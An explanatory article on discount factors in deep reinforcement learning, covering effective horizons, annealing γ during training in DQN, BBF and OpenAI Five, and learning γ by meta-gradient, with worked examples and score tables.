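# Learning, annealing and mixing discount factors in deep reinforcement learning

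## Discount factors and the different things called an agent's time preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight than sooner ones. For each step of delay, they multiply a reward's weight by the discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, the agent is myopic, meaning that only the next reward counts, and when γ is 1, all rewards have the same weight regardless of delay.

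The simplest practice is to keep one value of γ throughout training, but many agents built on deep neural networks are trained differently. Some engineers start with a low γ and raise it on a schedule. Others let gradient descent adjust γ during training, or have the agent learn values under many discount factors at once and then choose among them or combine them. It is then unclear whether the finished agent trades sooner rewards against later ones in the way its designers meant. This question is hard to state precisely because "time preference" can refer to at least four different things, which often have different values in ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

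### Returns, values and bootstrapping

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (in an Atari game, the pixels on the screen), picks an action and receives a reward, for instance the points it has just scored. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game. The plainest statement of the goal comes from Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*: find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. That sum contains no γ. Most algorithms work instead with the discounted return,

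r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a.

An algorithm can estimate these values without waiting for an episode to end, because the values of successive states depend on one another. The value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. This is the Bellman equation, and for the best possible policy it reads

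Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E stands for the expected value. The deep Q-network, or DQN, is an Atari agent that estimates Q with a neural network. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out how it uses the equation. For each remembered step the algorithm computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), from an older copy of the network's weights, and then moves the current estimate a little towards that target.

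Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. Since γ appears in every target, changing it changes the quantity the network learns to predict, as well as the speed and stability of learning. The training discount is the value of γ used in these updates at a given moment.

### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so a reward of 1 at every step forever has the same total value as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted rewards of 1. This number is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second and agents commonly hold each action for four frames, so they make 15 decisions a second.

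| γ | Effective horizon | In Atari play | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 6.7 seconds | 0.37 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 13 seconds | 0.61 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 11 minutes | 0.99 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still contribute to the return. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, but a reward 100 steps away keeps more than a third of its weight, and the weight falls below a hundredth only after about 460 steps. The horizon is also more sensitive to changes in γ near 1. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the horizon from 2 steps to 2.5, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the horizon to 200 steps.

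Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 2 after 100 steps, with nothing else at stake. At γ = 0.99, the sooner reward is worth 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 and the later one 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.732, so the agent should take the sooner one. Raising γ by half a percentage point, to 0.995, reverses the decision because the values become 0.951 and 1.212. The two options tie when γ¹⁰ = 2γ¹⁰⁰, or γ⁹⁰ = ½, which gives γ ≈ 0.9923 and a horizon of about 130 steps.

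Much larger changes in γ can have no effect. In this example, every γ from just above 0 to 0.992 leads to the same choice, and so does every γ from 0.993 to 1. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, draw on the general result that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which increasing γ further does not change the best policy. The threshold is 0.9923 here, but it might be 0.6 or 0.9999 in another task. It is therefore hard to judge how patient an agent will be from γ without also knowing the task's thresholds.

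### Four meanings of time preference

The choice between 1 and 2 helps to distinguish the meanings. If the designers want the highest score and do not mind when the points come, they would take the 2. The intended time preference is the trade-off the designers want the agent to make, and in this case it amounts to γ = 1.

An engineer on the same project may still set the training discount to 0.99 to help keep learning stable. If the agent then estimates its values accurately, it takes the reward of 1.

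A program that adjusts γ by itself needs a selection criterion, a quantity for deciding whether one training discount is better than another. Suppose one copy of an agent, trained at 0.99, collects 1 point after 10 steps, and another, trained at 0.995, collects 2 points after 100 steps. If the criterion is points scored, the program chooses 0.995. If the criterion is a return discounted at 0.99, the early point is worth 0.904 and the two later points are worth 0.732, so the program keeps the shorter horizon. Some adaptive methods do rely on a fixed discount like this, called the outer discount, which a later section on meta-gradients discusses. An adaptive method can therefore work perfectly by its own criterion and still settle on a γ that the designers would have rejected.

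Finally, an agent's revealed time preference is the trade-off shown by its choices after training. An observer who sees the agent take the reward of 1 over the later reward can infer that it behaves as if γ were below 0.9923. But the agent may never have found the later reward while exploring, or its network's estimate of that reward may be too low, and the observer could not tell either failure from impatience. Even a long record of choices may not fit a single γ, especially when the agent combines several discount factors. Whether such choices stay consistent over time is a separate problem.

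For adaptive methods, drift is a gap between revealed and intended time preference that arises because the method changed or mixed discount factors. An agent trained at a fixed discount factor of 0.99 also has a gap if its designers care only about the score, but that gap comes from the engineer's initial choice of discount factor, so it isn't drift. Anyone measuring drift has to subtract this initial gap first.

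### How Atari agents earn their scores

That built-in gap is very common. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that researchers who train agents on Atari games report the average undiscounted score per episode. This convention lets them compare algorithms trained with different values of γ on the same metric, but it also means that most agents are evaluated on a different objective from the one they were trained on.

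The same holds beyond Atari. According to *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021), the usual training discount for many simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, is 0.99, although the objective of interest in most applications is the undiscounted sum. The paper also says that γ should be at least 1 − 1/T to imitate an undiscounted objective over T steps, which is about 0.99996 for half an hour of Atari (27,000 decisions). Setting γ to 0.99 for such a game makes points seven seconds away count for little more than a third of points now, but nobody chooses that value because they want the agent to have that preference.

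In some tasks, though, the discount does express part of what the designers want. If the only reward in a maze is at the exit, an agent with γ = 1 has no reason to hurry, since it gets the same reward whenever it arrives. With γ below 1, each wasted step reduces the agent's discounted return. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar case to argue that the discount should ideally come from the task, but acknowledges that in deep reinforcement learning people lower it for stability even when the objective contains no discounting.

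In a published deep agent, γ is usually a setting of the learning algorithm, chosen like a learning rate, so we can't infer the designers' patience from it.

### Why a shorter training horizon can give a better policy

Engineers accept the mismatch because training with γ = 1 often gives poor results, even when measured by undiscounted return. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) describes tasks of up to 2,000 steps whose explicit goal was to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards. Training with lower discount factors nonetheless improved final undiscounted performance in every task. The paper still raises the concern that discounting could do harm, since long tasks often require an agent to give up immediate rewards. Researchers had so far clearly demonstrated harm from the mismatch only in small problems with known solutions, because they rarely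 know the best possible undiscounted return in complex ones.

Variance is part of the explanation. A return adds up many uncertain rewards, and a higher γ gives more of them nearly full weight. If every reward carries independent noise of variance σ², the discounted return has variance σ²/(1−γ²), which is about 50σ² at γ = 0.99, 100σ² at 0.995 and 5,000σ² at 0.9999. An agent learning from noisier returns needs correspondingly more experience to tell a good action from a lucky one. In actor-critic algorithms, one network (the actor) holds the policy and another (the critic) estimates values to guide it. In the experiments of *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), where the goal was the undiscounted return, the best discount for the critic was always below 1, and setting it to 1 usually lowered performance. Variance is probably not the only reason, since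 the paper also gives evidence that the discount affects how well the network can represent the values it has to learn.

Bootstrapping also makes high discount factors harder to use, because any error in the estimated value of the next state passes into the target for the current one, reduced only by the factor γ. If each update adds an error of size ε in the same direction, the errors can add up to ε/(1−γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 10,000ε at γ = 0.9999. Neural networks make this worse, because an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others in ways that are hard to predict. François-Lavet and colleagues identify error propagation and the resulting instability as the main obstacle to training DQN with a high discount factor.

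The remaining argument, which has the firmest theory behind it, is about overfitting. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the evaluation discount, which belongs to the problem and measures success, from the guidance discount, which the planner uses and which can be set freely. Their planner estimates from limited data how actions lead from state to state, then computes the best policy as if the estimate were true. With a guidance discount of 0, ties aside, it always returns the policy that picks the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the errors in its estimate. Raising the guidance discount γ adds policies that are optimal for some possible pattern of transitions and removes none. For a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the count goes from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A larger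 set of candidates gives a planner with poor data more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimate, just as an over-flexible statistical model fits noise.

From this they derive an upper bound on the loss with two parts. One part shrinks to zero as the guidance discount approaches the evaluation discount, and the other grows with the guidance discount and shrinks as data accumulate. The bound is loose, so it explains the direction of the effect but gives little idea of its size. With an evaluation discount of 0.99 and a guidance discount of 0.9, for example, the first part alone allows a loss of 90 per cent of the largest value any policy could have.

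Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. They tried eleven guidance discounts from 0 to 0.99 and scored every resulting policy with a discount of 0.99. The best guidance discount, averaged over problems, rose with the amount of data but stayed below roughly 0.65. So designers who cared about a horizon of 100 steps would have done best to train with a horizon of about 3 steps.

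The same paper contains a small forerunner of the adaptive methods. The planner computed policies from one part of the data under each candidate discount, tested them on the held-out part at the designers' own discount of 0.99, and kept the candidate that did best. This came close to the best fixed choice at every data size. Because only the training discount varied, a low γ was chosen only where it seemed to serve the long-run goal. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method can still be biased, because a model estimated from a small held-out set contains too little of the world's randomness and can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

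Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a related conclusion by a different route. A regulariser is a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. They take TD(0), the basic bootstrapped method for estimating a value function, and show that running it with a discount γ below the evaluation discount γₑ produces exactly the same sequence of network weights as running it with γₑ and three adjustments: rewards multiplied by γₑ/γ, a learning rate multiplied by γ/γₑ, and an added penalty λV(s)², where

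λ = (γₑ − γ) / 2γ.

Factoring γ/γₑ out of the ordinary update leaves the update for γₑ with larger rewards, minus a term proportional to V(s). That term is the gradient of the penalty, so lowering the discount factor is equivalent to penalizing large value estimates. If γₑ is 1, a training discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.005, and one of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.125. The penalty applies to each state in proportion to how often the agent visits it, so it does not affect states that never appear in the data.

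Amit and colleagues tested whether this helps deep agents by training TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on MuJoCo tasks with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scoring the results on undiscounted reward. At 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 was best; with less experience, lower values generally did better. Results varied between tasks, and in some, an ordinary penalty on the critic's weights, with γ held at 0.999, improved results more than lowering γ did. This suggests that a short horizon is one of several ways to get the same protection.

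Poor observations can have an effect similar to scarce data. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98, and added noise to the agents' observations. Without noise, the highest discount factor scored best. With moderate noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise, none of the five produced a working policy.

These results are consistent with each other, but they do not justify a low discount factor in every setting. Jiang et al. and Amit et al. both study scarce data, and their argument for a low γ weakens as data accumulate. For an Atari agent trained for tens of millions of steps, variance and propagated error are more likely reasons to keep γ low.

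### A case that turns on γ

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite need, for a longer horizon, and how much depends on the rest of the design. In the study, agents learn to control a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and selects candidate solutions. The search problem, OneMax, is to find a hidden string of n bits, where a guess scores one point for each correct bit. At each step the agent sets the population size, and its reward is the progress made minus the number of guesses used. Theorists have already derived a good rule for this problem, which provides a benchmark for the agents.

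A good run takes about 67 steps for n = 50 and about 150 for n = 100. The conventional γ of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, so only the shorter run fits within it. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that agents fail when runs outlast the effective horizon, and tested five discounts. They say that about 33 per cent of rewards in the longer run get less than half their full weight. The correct share is over half, because at 0.99 the weight drops below one half after 69 steps, which strengthens their argument.

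The table gives the running time of the best policies for n = 300, divided by n, so lower is better. DDQN refines DQN, and PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The rule from theory, restricted to the same population sizes as the agents, scores 6.30, and the best known policy scores 5.75.

| γ | DDQN, plain reward | DDQN, shifted reward | PPO, plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
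| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.51 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.53 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 8.40 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.49 |

With the plain reward, DDQN's success depends on γ. DDQN performs far worse than the rule from theory at γ = 0.99, but better at 0.9998 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues also tried dividing the reward by n, which gave broadly similar results, although learning with high discount factors remained unstable.

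Reward shifting subtracts a constant at every step, which makes untried actions look better by comparison and encourages exploration. With this shift, the conventional discount factor of 0.99 works best, and higher ones give worse results. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the shift causes this, because a constant b at each step moves the values by b/(1−γ), which is 100b at γ = 0.99 and grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. The network's gradients grew large at high discount factors but then settled instead of exploding, and they also grew at 0.99, where learning went well.

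A higher γ did not improve PPO under the plain reward. With the divided reward it improved for smaller n, but at n = 300 it stayed well short of the rule from theory at every discount. Variance is again the likely reason. The variance of the return stayed near 20 for all run lengths at γ = 0.99, but rose steeply with run length at γ = 1.

In every column, the aim was to finish the search with as little work as possible, and no one's time preference changed. Yet the best training discount for DDQN moved from 1 to 0.99 when a constant was added to the reward, while for PPO the choice of discount hardly mattered.

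## Raising the discount factor during training

A low discount factor γ usually makes learning easier, while a high one is often closer to what the designers want. One compromise is annealing, or starting with a low γ and raising it gradually during training. In 1997, Prokhorov and Wunsch suggested a version of this for adaptive critics, an early type of neural-network controller, in which γ starts at 0 and rises only after learning has had some success. François-Lavet and colleagues applied the idea to deep Q-networks in 2015, but they raised γ on a schedule, regardless of how well the agent was doing. They were motivated by the marshmallow experiments, in which young children chose between one treat now and two later. Children's ability to wait develops markedly only at about three or four, so they thought it plausible that pursuing immediate rewards is a good way to learn at first.

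### A horizon that grows by 2 per cent

After every epoch of 250,000 steps, the program sets

γₖ₊₁ = 1 − 0.98(1 − γₖ).

The gap between γ and 1 therefore shrinks by 2 per cent per epoch. The effective horizon is the inverse of that gap, so it grows by about 2 per cent per epoch and doubles roughly every 34 epochs, or 8.6 million steps. γ reaches 0.99 after 80 epochs (20 million steps), so the gap must have started at 0.01/0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05, with γ near 0.95.

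| Steps of training | γ | Effective horizon | In Atari play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 20 steps | 1.3 seconds |
| 10 million | 0.978 | 45 steps | 3 seconds |
| 20 million | 0.990 | 100 steps | 6.7 seconds |
| 30 million | 0.9955 | 224 steps | 15 seconds |
| 50 million | 0.9991 | 1,130 steps | 75 seconds |

The last two rows apply only if γ keeps rising after 20 million steps. François-Lavet and colleagues stopped raising γ at 0.99 in most of their experiments. Without this limit, the horizon would become eleven times longer over the final 30 million steps.

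### Scores at 20 and 50 million steps

François-Lavet and colleagues trained DQN on five Atari games with five random seeds per game, once with γ fixed at 0.99 and once with the rising schedule. These are the average scores at 20 million steps, with the lowest and highest seeds in brackets.

| Game | Fixed γ | Rising γ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-bert | 7,960 (7,527–8,262) | 13,031 (12,828–13,351) |
| Seaquest | 4,072 (2,941–4,774) | 6,095 (2,570–11,717) |
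| Enduro | 846 (777–950) | 996 (929–1,099) |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 (8,379–9,201) | 9,741 (9,011–10,389) |
| Breakout | 363 (346–374) | 356 (351–362) |

The evidence is strongest in Q-bert, where the worst run with a rising γ scored 55 per cent higher than the best run with a fixed γ. Gains were smaller in Enduro and Beam Rider, with some overlap between the scores of the two groups of runs, and Breakout showed no gain.

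The average score on Seaquest rose by half, but only because two of the five runs scored above 11,000. The other three scored 2,570, 2,575 and 2,583, below every run with a fixed γ, and the median fell from 4,280 to 2,583. Their similar scores suggest that these three agents got stuck at the same point in the game.

All these figures also come from each run's best evaluation, which may not be its last. A run that peaked early and then collapsed would get the same figure as one that held the same peak, so the table can't show whether annealing makes the finished agent more reliable.

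Most of the advantage on Q-bert had disappeared by 50 million steps. The next table adds a sixth game and a third group of runs, in which the learning rate fell as γ rose.

| Game | Both fixed | Rising γ only | Rising γ, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-bert | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Seaquest | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Enduro | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
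| Breakout | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

Raising γ alone improved the score by 8 to 14 per cent on three games and slightly lowered it on the other three. On Q-bert, then, annealing mainly produced a good policy sooner, which matches the original claim that it reduces the number of learning steps. These figures are less reliable than the earlier ones because François-Lavet and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used, and the first two Enduro scores are identical to those of the first seeds at 20 million steps. The figures may come from single runs whose best Enduro result came early, or the matching scores may be a copying mistake.

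The largest gains came with the falling learning rate. François-Lavet and colleagues give its starting value as 0.005 and call this twice the original rate, but the original was 0.00025, so they probably meant 0.0005. The program multiplied the rate by 0.98 every epoch, so it fell below the original after about 34 epochs and stayed there for more than four fifths of the run.

The comparison has no control with γ fixed at 0.99 and the same falling learning rate, so the improvement on Seaquest from about 6,000 to 16,124 could be due to the learning rate alone or to the combination of the two schedules.

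### Overestimation and getting stuck

The argument for starting with a low discount factor is that bootstrapping passes errors from state to state. DQN's targets use the highest estimate for the next state. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest is more likely to be too high than too low, so the targets tend to be too high as well. With γ at 0.95, such an error halves after about 14 steps, but at 0.9991 that takes about 770. A low discount factor therefore limits the damage at the start of training, when the network's estimates are worst.

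François-Lavet and colleagues let γ rise past 0.99 on Q-bert and Seaquest. Scores fell severely while the average value estimate climbed. Together, these changes point to overestimation. Higher estimates alone would be weak evidence of it, because a longer horizon includes more rewards and should raise them anyway. When the researchers instead held γ at 0.99 and kept lowering the learning rate, the estimates came down again.

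Starting with a low discount factor reduces errors in the agent's value estimates, but it also reduces accidental exploration. An agent with mistaken values sometimes tries actions that a better-informed agent would skip, and these can lead it to something useful. François-Lavet and colleagues saw Seaquest agents settle into a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve although a much better one exists. These agents kept getting the same low score and never reached some parts of the game. In one illustrated case, a simple rule fixed this by increasing the share of random actions until the agent escaped. François-Lavet and colleagues concluded that an agent should ideally adjust its discount factor, learning rate and exploration together while it learns.

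### Annealing after every reset

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for annealing. It presents BBF, an Atari agent designed to learn a game from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. BBF's main version updates its network eight times per step. This risks overfitting to early experience, so after every 40,000 updates BBF partly resets the network, returning the final layers to random weights and moving the earlier ones halfway towards random weights.

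After each reset, BBF raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997 over 10,000 updates and holds it there for the remaining 30,000. The horizon grows from 33 steps to 333, or from about 2 seconds of play to 22. A full run contains 800,000 updates, so BBF repeats this schedule about twenty times.

BBF's targets add up several observed rewards before using the network's estimate of everything that follows. Over the same 10,000 updates, BBF also lowers the number of observed rewards from 10 to 3. Together, the two schedules raise the estimate's weight in the target from 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 right after a reset, when the estimate is least accurate, to 0.997³ = 0.99 at the end of those updates.

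Schwarzer and colleagues removed BBF's components one at a time and trained each reduced agent on 26 games, with 15 runs per game. The rising discount did better than a fixed one. They repeated the test on 29 games not used to design the agent, and all the components, including the discount schedule, again brought large improvements. These results support raising the discount more firmly than the original DQN results do, because they cover far more games and runs and the rest of the agent was left unchanged.

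The end point of 0.997 came from MuZero and EfficientZero, two agents that plan ahead with a learned model of the game. It is well above the value at which DQN's scores began to fall, so the apparent limit of 0.99 was specific to that version of DQN and its settings. Schwarzer and colleagues did not explain why they wanted a discount factor that high.

### OpenAI Five

The longest horizons appear in OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a game lasts about 45 minutes and the agent acts every 0.133 seconds, which adds up to some 20,000 decisions. They measure the horizon in seconds of game time, as 0.133/(1−γ), and raised it from 60 to 840 during a training run that lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019.

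| Horizon | γ | Steps | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 450 | 0.00005 | OpenAI Five, first value |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 1,350 | 0.04 | Rerun, first value |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 2,700 | 0.19 | Rerun, second value |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 6,300 | 0.49 | OpenAI Five, last value |

Even with the final discount factor, the training objective differs from the goal of winning. In the first minute of a 45-minute game, a reward for victory is discounted to only about 4 per cent of its full value. The agent also received smaller rewards during the game, for instance for collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues found these rewards important for successful training.

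When the team saw the agent's improvement plateau, they changed the horizon and other settings, usually phasing in each change over one to three days. This is closer to Prokhorov and Wunsch's advice than to a fixed schedule. The team's list of major changes and their dates includes new versions of the game and changes to the network, its inputs and its actions, but not changes to the horizon.

The record is clearer for Rerun, a second agent that Berner and colleagues trained from scratch with the final code, starting on 18 May 2019. Its horizon began at 180 seconds and rose to 360 from about day 20, in early June. They had planned to raise it to 840, but Rerun overtook OpenAI Five first and won more than 98 per cent of games against OpenAI Five's final version. They therefore judged that OpenAI Five's increase from 360 to 840 seconds had not mattered in the end.

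They also took an agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training at several different horizons, and measured how often each new version beat the original. Longer horizons led to more wins, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. This supports lengthening the horizon of an agent that already plays well, but it doesn't show that the short horizon helped earlier, since none of the versions had trained at a long horizon from the beginning.

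Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, explain the high final discount as a way to favour destroying towers and winning over short-term gains such as kills. To find out how far ahead the agent planned, they trained small networks to predict future events from its internal state. They found signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead, far less than the 14-minute horizon used to weight rewards in training. The small networks could have missed longer plans because they discounted future events with a two-minute horizon. Still, an agent can be trained with a 14-minute horizon without making 14-minute plans.

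### When a schedule makes no difference

In *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping*, Chau (2021) tried a more extreme schedule, starting at γ = 0. The work builds on a robot system that pushes and grasps, but the task was only to push simulated cubes and cuboids into separate goal regions. The first version of the system failed badly with γ fixed at 0.99. Only 19 per cent of its actions changed anything in the scene, and its value estimates rose to between 50 and 55, far above the true values.

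Chau then replaced the network and added double Q-learning, in which the current network picks the best next action and an older copy, the target network, estimates that action's value. This makes an error in one network less likely to inflate the target. In some runs, Chau also raised γ from 0 to its final value over the first 10,000 iterations, increasing it only when the target network changed. At γ = 0 the target is the immediate reward, so an untrained network's random estimates cannot affect it.

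The schedule had no visible effect on performance, but at very high discounts the estimates diverged without double Q-learning. Double Q-learning may have already removed most of the overestimation that the schedule was supposed to prevent. If so, annealing should help most in agents that have no other protection against overestimation, although BBF has several and still benefited from annealing.

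Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, made high discount factors usable without a schedule. DQN's training loss, the squared gap between its estimates and their targets, can jump when the algorithm copies new weights into the target network, and repeated jumps can make learning diverge. Their algorithm, C-DQN, calculates two losses for each stored step, one using the target network's estimate of the next state's value and one using the current network's, and minimizes the larger. Copying the weights makes the two networks identical, so it cannot raise this loss.

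This stability let them choose a different γ for each game, between 0.99 and 0.9998, using a simple heuristic based on how often rewards appear. They did not use the highest value everywhere because distant rewards are often irrelevant to learning a task, and having to predict them makes the task harder to learn. They also found that above 0.9999, the differences the network must learn become about as small as the noise in its updates. High discounts clearly helped on Skiing, Private Eye and Venture, whereas ordinary DQN was unstable or diverged on the difficult games they tested.

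How often rewards appear is a property of the game, so there is more reason to expect this rule to suit the task than a conventional 0.99. But the rule can conflict with the designers' intentions. If a game gives small points every second and a large bonus at the end, its rewards are frequent, but a player needs a long horizon to get the highest score.

### Habits from the short horizon

With a schedule, the designers choose the final γ in advance, and the program cannot settle on a lower value even if it works better. If an annealed agent drifts, the cause must therefore be what it learned while γ was rising. Agent57, a later Atari agent, instead selects its own discounts and tends to move from low to high ones.

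The earlier choice between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 2 after 100 shows how this could happen. The two options are worth the same at γ ≈ 0.9923, which BBF's schedule crosses. At 0.97 the sooner reward is worth 0.74 and the later one 0.10, while at 0.997 they are worth 0.97 and 1.48. An agent with accurate estimates of both would switch to the later reward as γ rose. But if taking the smaller reward ends the episode, an agent that has learned to take it will rarely reach the larger one and may never collect enough data to learn its value. It would then behave more impatiently than its final γ implies.

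Theory rules this out in simple cases. Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action converges to the correct values for the final γ from any starting point if it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls slowly enough. Deep agents do not reliably explore that widely, and François-Lavet and colleagues' learning rate falls too fast to meet the second condition. In their longest runs, 82 per cent of the learning rate summed over all 200 epochs comes before γ reaches 0.99, so by this rough measure the agent does most of its learning with a shorter horizon than its final one.

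OpenAI Five may have formed such habits. Early in training it favoured large team fights over gathering resources for later, and Berner and colleagues observed that it kept much of this style as it improved. The original run also levelled off below the skill of Rerun, which used about a fifth of the computing power and never trained at a 60-second horizon. But the original run went through more than twenty major changes to the game, the network and its inputs, any of which could have held it back.

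BBF should be less prone to this problem because each reset erases much of what the network learned under the previous short horizon, and because three quarters of BBF's updates use the final discount.

A direct test would compare agents trained on a schedule with agents trained at the final γ throughout. Both groups would explore equally and train for much longer at the final γ, then choose between sooner and later rewards. None of the experiments described here did this. François-Lavet and colleagues came closest, since both of their groups reached 0.99, but they measured only game scores, and their five-seed comparison stopped just as the rising discount factor reached its final value. The three low Seaquest scores therefore come from agents that had barely trained at 0.99. By 50 million steps, the reported Seaquest scores were almost equal, at 6,016 with annealing and 6,150 without, so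 the disadvantage may have been temporary.

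## Learning the discount factor by meta-gradient

A schedule raises γ at a pace that an engineer chooses before training. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, instead use gradient descent to adjust γ while the agent learns. Their method makes an ordinary update to the agent, measures how well the updated agent does on other experience, and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have made the update better. The measurement uses a separate discount factor, the outer discount γ′, which an engineer still has to choose by hand and which stays fixed throughout training.

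### From an update to a gradient for γ

Let θ stand for the weights of the agent's network and τ for a short stretch of play. An ordinary update changes the weights to

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, γ),

where f is the change that the learning algorithm makes. In the Atari agent, f raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate, moves that estimate towards the observed return, and keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. The return contains γ, so a different γ would have produced different weights.

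The program then takes another stretch of play, τ′, and evaluates the new weights with a meta-objective J′(τ′, θ′, γ′). For an agent that has to choose actions, J′ is the return of its policy, discounted at γ′. Since γ can affect J′ only through the new weights, the chain rule gives

∂J′/∂γ = (∂J′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dγ).

Here ∂J′/∂θ′ is the rate at which performance changes with the weights, and dθ′/dγ is the rate at which the weights change with γ. Their product is the meta-gradient. When it is positive, a higher γ would have led to a better update, so the program raises γ a little.

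The current weights also depend on γ through all the earlier updates. The full derivative is

dθ′/dγ = (I + ∂f/∂θ)(dθ/dγ) + ∂f/∂γ,

where I is the identity matrix. The term ∂f/∂θ has a row and a column for every weight, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Xu and colleagues avoid it by keeping a running approximation of the derivative, called a trace:

z′ = μz + ∂f/∂γ.

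The constant μ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the influence of earlier updates fades. The Atari experiments use μ = 0, so z′ is just ∂f/∂γ. The meta-gradient then reflects only γ's effect on the latest update. This saves computation but can introduce a short-horizon bias, discussed in the next section.

Plain gradient steps could push γ above 1 or below 0. To prevent this, the program stores an unbounded number x and sets γ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the logistic function. The effective horizon is then 1 + eˣ, so adding a fixed amount to x lengthens a long horizon by a nearly fixed percentage. Xu and colleagues adjusted x with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient, at a learning rate of 0.001. While successive gradients agree, each update moves x by about 0.001 and the horizon by about 0.1 per cent, so doubling the horizon from 100 steps to 200 takes about 700 updates. A full Atari run has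 roughly 78,000 updates, which is enough for γ to change substantially.

The check requires no extra play, because the program uses each stretch of experience both to train the agent and to evaluate updates made on other stretches. But it slows training from about 20,000 steps a second to 13,000. Xu and colleagues point out that population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, could also tune γ but would multiply the computation by the size of the population.

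### One update by hand

Consider again the choice between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 2 after 100. Suppose that the agent has a single weight θ and takes the later reward with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts at θ = 0, so p is one half. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses exact expected returns instead of sampled play and has no critic. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's update is

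f = 0.1 × p(1−p) × (2γ¹⁰⁰ − γ¹⁰).

At γ = 0.99, this comes to 0.1 × 0.25 × (0.732 − 0.904) = −0.0043. The new weight is θ′ = −0.0043, which makes the agent very slightly more likely to take the sooner reward.

To find out what a different γ would have done, differentiate f with respect to γ:

∂f/∂γ = 0.1 × 0.25 × (200γ⁹⁹ − 10γ⁹) = 1.62.

With μ = 0, this is the trace. It is positive because raising γ increases the value of the later reward more than the value of the earlier one. The remaining part is the effect of the weight on performance, ∂J′/∂θ′ = 0.25 × (2γ′¹⁰⁰ − γ′¹⁰), which depends on the outer discount γ′.

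| Outer discount γ′ | ∂J′/∂θ′ | Meta-gradient | Effect on γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.043 | −0.070 | falls |
| 0.995 | 0.065 | 0.105 | rises |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.405 | rises |

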